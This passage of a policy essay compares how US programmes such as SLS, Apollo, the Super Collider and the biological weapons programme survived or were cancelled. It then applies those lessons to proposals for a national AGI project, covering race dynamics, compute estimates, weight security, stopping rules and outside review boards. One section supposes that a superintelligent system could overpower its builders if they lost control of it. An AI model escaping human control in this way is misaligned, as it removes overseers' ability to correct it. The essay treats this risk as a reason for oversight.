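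In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed retiring SLS after its third flight, saying that each launch cost about $4 billion. Two months later Congress gave the rocket $4.1 billion for the fourth and fifth Artemis missions. Supporters of SLS had secured the money by getting it into a very large tax and spending bill that their party was determined to pass. The bill cleared the Senate by 51 votes to 50 and the House by 218 to 214, but hardly any members can have based their vote on SLS.

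Congress has protected NASA as a whole since then. For 2027 the administration asked for $18.8 billion, but a Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion and a House committee $24.4 billion, as Smith reported in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026). The House committee would keep the total almost the same as in 2026 but shift about $1.3 billion from science to the rest of NASA. The Senate subcommittee also wants NASA to make a mission to collect rocks from Mars part of its human exploration programme, where its funding might be safer.

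Local jobs may not be the only reason for these votes. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, Republicans justified NASA's budget as a way to beat China to the Moon. A senator from Alabama could sincerely believe that, want the jobs, or both, and would vote the same way.

### Why NASA's budget fell before the landing

Apollo supported far more jobs than the Space Launch System (SLS), but those jobs did not save the programme. NASA's share of the federal budget fell from 4.4% in 1966 to about 1% within a decade. By 1970, more than half of Apollo's 400,000 jobs had gone.

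Some of this decline was bound to happen. The Planetary Society notes that spending on a project like Apollo usually peaks before the project reaches its goal, as engineers finish developing the hardware and move on to making and flying it. By 1966 NASA had paid for most of the design work, test stands and launch facilities. It no longer needed as many people, and its leaders could see that they would probably reach the Moon in time.

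NASA's funding peaked slightly too early for the Vietnam War to explain the peak, though the war is often blamed for the fall that followed. Congress voted NASA $5.25 billion for the fiscal year that began in July 1964, and a little less for the next. The United States had about 23,000 troops in Vietnam at the end of 1964, and the expensive part of the war was still to come. NASA's spending peaked in 1966 because agencies spend money some time after Congress votes it.

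The Vietnam War better explains why nothing as large replaced Apollo. By the end of 1967 the United States had more than 480,000 troops in Vietnam, and President Johnson was also paying for new health and anti-poverty programmes. He asked Congress for a tax increase, which it approved in 1968 on condition of $6 billion in spending cuts. NASA was an easy target, especially after a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967. The agency scaled back its plans for later missions and stopped ordering Saturn V rockets.

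Kennedy had given Apollo a goal that everyone could understand, which also made the programme easy to stop. Once astronauts had landed on the Moon, supporters needed a new reason to continue. In 1970, NASA cancelled the last three planned landings. In its 1973 budget proposal, it wrote that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no more money. By then Nixon had approved the space shuttle, partly with aerospace jobs in mind, so some of the companies and workers had other work.

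### The Super Collider's single state

The Superconducting Super Collider was in some ways most popular before its site was chosen. President Reagan approved it in January 1987, at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. Twenty-five states offered sites, so members of Congress from all of them had some reason to support it. In November 1988 the Department of Energy chose Texas, and the other states lost the chance to host it.

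The cost estimate rose to $8.25 billion by 1991 and to more than $11 billion by 1993. Inflation and a decision to use magnets with a wider beam opening accounted for part of the increase. The government had hoped that other countries would contribute about $1.7 billion, but it received very little of this. Some physicists in other fields opposed the collider because they thought it would take money from their own research.

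The Superconducting Super Collider, which was being built in Texas, also lost powerful supporters. Jim Wright of Texas, the House speaker, resigned in 1989. In January 1993 George H. W. Bush, a Texan, left the presidency, and Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas became Treasury secretary. The House had voted to stop the collider in 1992, by 232 votes to 181, but the Senate restored its funding. In June 1993 the House voted against it again, by 280 to 150. The Senate again tried to keep the project going, but in October the House refused by almost two to one, and the Senate gave way.

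The day before the June vote on the collider, the House had voted 216 to 215 to keep the planned space station. At least 60 members must have voted to keep the station and stop the collider. Both projects were expensive, late and over budget, and Congress was worried about the deficit both times. But the station had contractors in many states. Cohen had told Michaud in 1991 that the station's appeal was mainly as a pork barrel.

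The comparison is imperfect because the station had foreign partners who had already committed money, and President Clinton had just ordered a cheaper design. The collider also had contracts outside Texas, though the tunnel, the laboratory and most of the jobs were there.

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider after about $2 billion had been spent, including a large contribution from Texas, and contractors had dug roughly a quarter of the tunnel. More than four fifths of the cost was still to come. A legislator who compared only the remaining cost with the likely benefits could reasonably have voted either way. Congress provided $640 million to shut the project down, and many of the physicists eventually worked on Europe's Large Hadron Collider.

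### A programme that ended with an announcement

Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969 without waiting for Congress, after his administration had reviewed the weapons for about six months. The United States would destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research.

Large tests over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that American biological weapons could infect people over a wide area, and the army had a production plant in Arkansas. But officials could think of few situations in which a president would use them. The weapons acted slowly and depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also relatively cheap, so developing them further might mainly help poorer countries that could not afford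 a nuclear arsenal.

The military leadership would have preferred to keep biological weapons as an option but did not fight hard for them. The weapons took a tiny share of the defence budget and were not central to any of the armed services. The army also kept its chemical weapons, so the officers and scientists who worked on both could continue their chemical work. Nixon promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons.

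Secrecy probably also helped Nixon. It had protected the programme from critics but left it with few defenders. The work was concentrated in Maryland and Arkansas, and most members of Congress had no constituents who depended on it. But many people were angry about chemical and biological weapons, particularly after nerve gas from an army test apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968.

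The staff of the US biological weapons programme eventually got other work. In 1971 Nixon announced that much of the main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, would become a cancer research centre, and the government turned the Arkansas plant into a centre for studying poisons. Both changes came well after the 1969 decision to end the programme, so they cannot explain why it met so little resistance at first, but they may have prevented a campaign to reverse it. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin despite orders to destroy such stocks.

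### When cancellation is easier

Put side by side, these programmes suggest some conditions that make cancellation easier.

| Programme | What existed at the time | Where the benefits went | Alternative for those who lost work | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Launch System | Factories and a rocket that had flown | Mostly a few states, with small suppliers in many others | Possibly private rocket companies | Congress kept it |
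| Apollo | Everything needed for more landings | Many states | The space shuttle, for some | The White House, NASA and Congress wound it down |
| Clinch River | Designs and components, but no reactor | Tennessee and contractors elsewhere | Other nuclear research | The Senate ended it |
| Super Collider | About a quarter of the tunnel | Mostly Texas | Research abroad, for some physicists | The House ended it |
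| US biological weapons | Laboratories, a factory and stocks of weapons | Mostly Maryland and Arkansas | Defensive, cancer and toxicology research | The president ended it |

A programme is easier to cancel when little has been built, because more money is left to save and fewer people depend on the work. This was the case with Clinch River and the Super Collider. The biological weapons programme and Apollo were also ended, although the first had a working factory and the second had rockets left over.

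Concentrating a project's benefits in one state also seems to affect its political support, but it can help or hurt. Tennessee's importance in the Senate prevented Clinch River's cancellation for years, while Texas could protect the Super Collider only as long as it had enough influence in Washington. A project in one state is vulnerable mainly when that state's politicians lose power or have nothing left to trade.

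Offering other work to the people who lose theirs reduces resistance to ending a programme, though the offer often comes too late to explain why the government decided to end it. Replacement work also costs money, and a government that moves everyone to another project of doubtful value saves little by ending the first.

To end a programme, someone outside it needs the power to make a cancellation last, as well as a reason to want one. Nixon could end the biological weapons programme because he was commander in chief and few members of Congress objected. The Trump administration wanted to retire SLS, but Congress controlled the money.

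Five programmes are far too few to establish any of this. They are all American, none is typical, and the four that ended did so in very different circumstances. With four conditions and five cases, a pattern is easy to find afterwards. Apollo also achieved its goal, so it was hardly cancelled in the same sense as the others.

Hart studied a larger sample of a different kind, 53 energy demonstration projects that the Department of Energy began between 2009 and 2011. By June 2017, 28 were complete, 11 were still officially active and 14 had ended early. Many of the largest projects were among those that ended early, which suggests that size alone does not protect a project. But private partners were paying about half the cost of a typical project and could decide that it was not worth finishing. Few of the projects were close to the size of Apollo or the Super Collider.

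The most useful case in Hart's sample is FutureGen, a plan for a power station in Illinois that would capture its carbon dioxide and store it underground. The Bush administration withdrew in 2008 because of rising costs. Illinois politicians, including Barack Obama, then a senator, wanted it restored, and in 2010 his administration revived it with money from a law passed to fight the recession. That law required the project to spend all its federal money by 30 September 2015. When it fell behind, members of Congress from Illinois and nearby states asked the government to keep it going, but the Department of Energy ended it rather than ask Congress for more time.

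Once a deadline of this kind passes, a project's supporters must win a vote to continue it, whereas normally its opponents must win one to stop it. Congress has used a similar method to close military bases, which are at least as popular locally as technology projects. An independent commission draws up a list of bases, and Congress can reject the whole list but cannot remove individual bases. Members agreed to this procedure in advance because they knew they would find it hard to vote to close bases one at a time.

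## What the historical cases can teach about governing AI

In November 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually defined as artificial intelligence (AI) that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Other writers use the same history to warn against such a programme.

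### Arguments for and against a state project

The best-known argument for a state AI project is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He forecast that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AGI to lead quickly to *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, and thought this would give its owner a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He also doubted that private companies could keep their work from Chinese spies. If he is right on every point, it would be dangerous for the United States to come second and reckless to leave the work to start-ups.

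*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, and concludes that racing to build it would be a mistake. China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its own survival, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. The United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it kept the project secret, or if the rivals thought they could win the race themselves.

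Winning would be dangerous too. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it, if its builders lost control of it. If they kept control, a few people would have so much power that democratic checks might not restrain them.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would rather that nobody raced but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 points to each state, racing against a state that holds back is worth 8, and racing against another racer is worth 3. Holding back while the other races is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when:

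*10p > 8p + 3(1 − p)*

This is true when *p* is above 60%. If winning alone were worth 12 points instead of 8, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a *prisoner's dilemma*. Cooperation therefore makes sense only if victory is worth less than mutual restraint and each state has good reason to believe that the other is holding back.

Katzke and Futerman think states could check an agreement on superintelligence because such a project would look very different from civilian AI. History gives strong reason to doubt this. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and expanded its programme anyway. Its weapons factories could pass for vaccine plants, and a superintelligence project might be similarly hard to identify, since companies train commercial models on the same chips in the same kind of building. Katzke and Futerman's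 argument is also weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive military advantage, though that person has less reason to hurry.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield looks for an alternative to private development and a national project. Belfield, who had earlier warned about races against imaginary rivals, expects the most advanced AI to become too expensive for anyone except the largest companies and governments. He compares both options with a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, and ranks the three on seven properties.

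Belfield ranks the allied partnership first on five of the criteria, including legitimacy and safety. He ranks a national project first on security but last on three others, because he considers it the most likely to start a race, provoke a conflict and be misused by the people in charge. On feasibility, he puts private development first because it already exists, a national project second and the allied partnership last. He therefore considers a national project easier to set up than the partnership he favours.

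The rankings are his own judgements, and a rival may find an alliance no more reassuring than a single country. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one explanation is that Soviet leaders saw it as a way to preserve the American lead.

Belfield's model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter, which several allies helped to pay for. He admits the aircraft is notorious for delays and overruns. He puts its initial research and development at $400 billion, but that figure is closer to the cost of developing and buying the whole American fleet.

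### Forty-three comparisons with nuclear weapons

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up their references. She sorted the works into four problem areas.

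| Problem area | Nuclear precedent | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | The bomb project and the first plans for international control | Radical proposals can get a serious hearing for a few years after a shock |
| International security | Deterrence and arms races | States might deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage data centres |
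| International institutions | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and arms control treaties | Inspectors may find advanced chips easier to monitor than software |
| Domestic safety | Regulation of nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

Critics of the analogy say the two technologies are too different. AI is software with thousands of civilian uses, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree on how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful. Nuclear strategists developed precise terms for situations in which rivals can destroy each other, and analysts can use these terms to describe where AI differs. The plans of the 1940s also make bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving up control of atomic weapons.

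She is right about both of these uses, though neither shows that a particular nuclear policy would work for AI. She also argues that it is useful to discover that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Many of the works conclude, for example, that governments should not simply copy the IAEA, because software changes fast and is hard to inspect. But if a policy counts as a lesson whether or not it fits AI, nearly any comparison will look valuable. Researchers also have to study software to find out that it is hard to inspect, so the nuclear case is mainly useful for deciding what to ask.

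Her selection may also make the analogy look stronger than it is. She left out works that discussed it but didn't examine a nuclear case in enough depth or didn't make recommendations, so she was less likely to include writers who simply reject the comparison.

### How large an AI Manhattan Project could be

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates how much computing power a national project could buy. Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. By Berg and Ho's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and xAI's Grok 3, the largest known model in mid-2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶.

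They started with shares of GDP. The Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% would be about $122 billion a year in today's economy, and NASA's 0.8% at the height of Apollo would be about $244 billion. They then worked out what $244 billion a year would buy over three years:

- Hardware takes 80% of the money, or about $195 billion a year.
- Each dollar buys 22 billion operations per second in the first year and 30% more in each later year. By the third year, the chips can together perform 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.
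- The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and uses 40% of the chips' capacity.
- Calculating with less precise numbers doubles the speed.

Multiplying these together gives:

*1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations*

Berg and Ho also considered what would happen if the government pooled the chips that American companies were likely to own anyway. They extrapolated the sales of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and added $99 billion of existing hardware to about $230 billion of new purchases a year. The total was equivalent to 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which they thought could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. But under the assumptions in the first calculation, those chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹, close to the paper's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027. The headline figure is 500 times the computation used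 to train Grok 3.

Electricity did not seem to be an obstacle. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies were already planning to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first, as it did for vaccine makers during the pandemic.

The imagined project is much larger than the Manhattan Project relative to the economy. Spending 0.8% of GDP a year for three years would total 2.4% of one year's GDP, compared with about 0.75% for the whole Manhattan Project and 3% for Apollo. An AI project with the same total share of GDP as the Manhattan Project would cost about $230 billion and buy a little under a third as much computing power as the imagined project, enough for roughly 4 × 10²⁸ operations. That would still be around a hundred times as many as were used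 to train Grok 3.

By 2026 private companies were investing on this scale without a national project. Early that year Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta told investors that they expected their capital investments for the year to total about $500 billion, twice the annual budget in Berg and Ho's calculation. Some of the money is for warehouses and data centres abroad, and many of the chips it buys will serve customers rather than train new models.

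Training runs are harder to check because the leading companies do not usually publish how many operations each run uses. An earlier Epoch report examined whether the largest runs could keep growing fourfold each year. At that rate, counting from Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026, one-fortieth of the figure Berg and Ho give for a year later. A national project would have to close that gap in twelve months. To finish a 100-day run by the end of 2027, it would need its chips working by late September.

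A government could hardly buy and install enough hardware in time, so it would have to take over companies' data centres. Even then, developers normally need smaller trial runs before a very large one, and Berg and Ho warn that these take time. They also point out that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply.

Their estimate of the effect of pooling depends less on those dates. They think bringing the country's AI chips under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and save about a year, even with no extra money. A government could therefore add to private investment mainly through its authority to decide who uses the chips, much as Groves's priority ratings determined who got steel.

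### What governments had done by late 2026

The US government had not announced a crash programme to build AGI by December 2026. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads, has drawn the most comparisons with the Manhattan Project. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The administration has also presented it as part of a technological competition with China (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

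About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to their models. These sums are small compared with the historical programmes and private investment.

| Programme or investment | Money | Share of US GDP |
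|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $939 million | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1966 | About $3 billion | 0.4% |
| Berg and Ho's imagined AI project | $244 billion a year | 0.8% |
| Genesis Mission, all federal commitments | More than $5 billion | About 0.02%, even if agencies spent it all in one year |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, planned investment for 2026 | About $500 billion | About 1.6% |

Genesis has funded its projects so far through a much smaller $293 million call for proposals, described in Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (2026). Applications came from all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). By October there were 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists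 twelve of the larger ones, which share $159 million. They include a simulation of a fusion device, a search for better ways to extract rare-earth elements, and calculations in particle physics.

Interest from every state may not create the kind of political support that protects the Space Launch System, because unsuccessful applications bring no jobs and most of the awards are probably too small to sway votes.

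Scientists and officials disagree about where the Genesis money comes from. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* that most of the Department of Energy's early funding came from the department's ordinary annual budget.

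The journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the department's Office of Science, which spends $8.2 billion a year on research from biofuels to particle physics, could shrink as AI gained priority. The White House has since proposed cutting one of the office's largest programmes, Basic Energy Sciences, by 20%, according to the American Institute of Physics.

Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as diverting. A Genesis award for particle physics still pays for particle physics, so Gil can say that the money remains in research. But a physicist who has no use for AI can no longer compete for it.

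Genesis has a single head but has not reached full commitment, because it has neither a large budget of its own nor priority over others for scarce resources. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office in 2027, and both houses of Congress refused. A Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work. Its goal is also vague, since there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity.

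In October 2026 Trump announced another initiative, the Super Intelligence Force, after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It is a task force on AI policy, not a programme to build anything. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It started work that month with a 120-day deadline and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

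The United States and China have also held talks about AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and contacts between the two governments continued in 2026. Governments agree on principles much more easily than on inspections, as the negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention found.

### Checking that a race exists

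The German bomb and the missile gap are good reasons to investigate a rival before starting a crash programme, but it is harder to know what to look for with AI. Analysts could count missile launchers, whereas a lead in AI could mean having the best model, the most chips or the most factories using the technology. Hatz found that most scholars avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology. China is competing in AI, and its secret work on lithography shows how badly it wants its own advanced chips, but neither fact shows that it has a crash programme to build superintelligence.

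Some of the researchers whose work Hatz reviews recommend tracking advanced chips, much as inspectors track uranium, because large data centres are easier to find than ideas. In one of the reviewed works, a study of nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker argues that this could make checking an AI agreement about as manageable as checking some nuclear agreements. However, chips do not emit radiation that inspectors could detect, and knowing where chips are does not reveal what they are being used to train.

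Intelligence about a rival country's programme is less useful when private companies are developing the technology. When the Alsos mission found no German bomb, the US government could have ended American work on the bomb by stopping the Manhattan Project, because no one else in the country was building one. If American spies established that China had no superintelligence project, the government would learn that it did not need a crash programme of its own, but American companies would still compete with each other and AI would keep advancing.

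A race between companies can also be dangerous without a foreign rival. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which the danger is greatest when competitors are closely matched. In that model, safety work can increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

### Planning for secrets to leak

The Manhattan Project gives reason to doubt that a secret lead would allow enough time to make AI safe. Some proposals would leave most safety research until just before AI becomes very powerful. Toby Ord, who wrote GovAI's study of the bomb, argues that if the main ideas behind advanced AI leaked as fast as the bomb's design did, rivals would be close behind and the leader would have very little time for that research.

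Theft could matter even more with AI. Soviet engineers had the stolen bomb design but still needed uranium and reactors. Training an AI model produces *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone who copies the weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels. That level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the best foreign intelligence services.

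Government protection would probably help, and it is one of the better arguments for a state project. But tight security weakens oversight, as it did in the Manhattan Project. Zaidi and Dafoe, cited by Hatz, conclude that secrecy can badly damage both an organisation's deliberations and the trust countries need to cooperate.

The commercial AI industry is less secretive than the Manhattan Project in one important way, because companies have to show customers what their models can do. Outsiders can therefore test the products, though they cannot see systems a company keeps for itself. A state project would have no customers, so it could hide its progress from its own public. It probably could not hide that progress from a foreign government with satellites, since its data centres would be enormous.

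A government can protect an AI model's weights as well as possible and still plan for a rival to obtain them. It would be a mistake to adopt a policy that is safe only if nobody steals them.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

No one in the Manhattan Project had the job of deciding what should happen if Germany turned out to have no bomb. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason for setting the conditions for stopping at the start, while changing course is still easy.

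Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes rules for when an imagined American project must stop. Managers would define the levels of risk at which work must stop, and developers would have to show before each new stage that it was safe to continue. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue, much as FutureGen's spending deadline did. Both staff and leaders could order an emergency pause, and they would have to report worrying AI abilities well before those abilities reached the level that required a pause.

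Reports would also be due whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor. Some companies already had similar rules when Hastings-Woodhouse wrote. OpenAI's called for safety tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 500-fold increase would trigger eight, four and three rounds of tests respectively. A crash programme that made that increase in one or two steps might pass several of these points at once.

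Such rules are hard to write for AI because it has no single, clear end point. It was obvious when an atomic bomb had exploded or astronauts had landed on the Moon, but AI systems improve unevenly, and people disagree about whether a given model counts as AGI. Stopping conditions therefore have to refer to specific test results, but Hastings-Woodhouse found that many of the companies' published thresholds were still vague in 2025.

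Her rules deal mainly with dangerous technology. The Manhattan Project continued after its original purpose had disappeared, which a safety test would not have detected. If the United States started an AI project because of China, it would also need to decide what evidence about China would lead it to end the project.

A company has another reason to ignore a stopping condition, because its customers and investors may move to a competitor while it pauses. A government could stop its own project without that loss, but to stop several companies at once it would need a law that covered them all. Even a legal threshold may not stop a project, as the Pentagon's decision to continue with the Sentinel missile showed.

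### Keeping outside review

Staw's experiment supports having people who did not start a project decide whether to continue it. The Manhattan Project had few such people, but Hastings-Woodhouse's design would provide several. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to forbid the training of a new model. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe and another would manage it. Staff could raise objections through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve each objection rather than just record it.

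She also wants urgent warnings to bypass the usual chain of command. Her model is a system for intelligence reports that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Private ownership could make outside review of AI easier. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it until Congress separated the two jobs in the 1970s. A government that built its own superintelligence would have the same conflict of interest, and secrecy would make it worse. If companies build the technology, the government can act as an independent inspector. Several works in Hatz's review recommend giving that role to a single public body. Others would let private auditors check how a company is run while public officials test its AI's most dangerous abilities.

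The inspectors would need expertise, and many of the people best qualified to judge advanced models work for the companies that make them. The inspectors' task would also be less definite than that of nuclear inspectors, because engineers know a good deal about how a reactor can fail, while a general-purpose model has many uses and may have abilities its developers have not noticed.

Outside reviewers can also be wrong. The Manhattan Project's reactors worked without the pilot stage that the Lewis committee wanted, so a committee with binding authority might have delayed the bomb needlessly. Whether an AI board should have that authority depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An unnecessary pause might let a rival catch up, but if a loss of control would be as catastrophic as Hastings-Woodhouse fears, one wrong approval could do far more harm than many unnecessary pauses.
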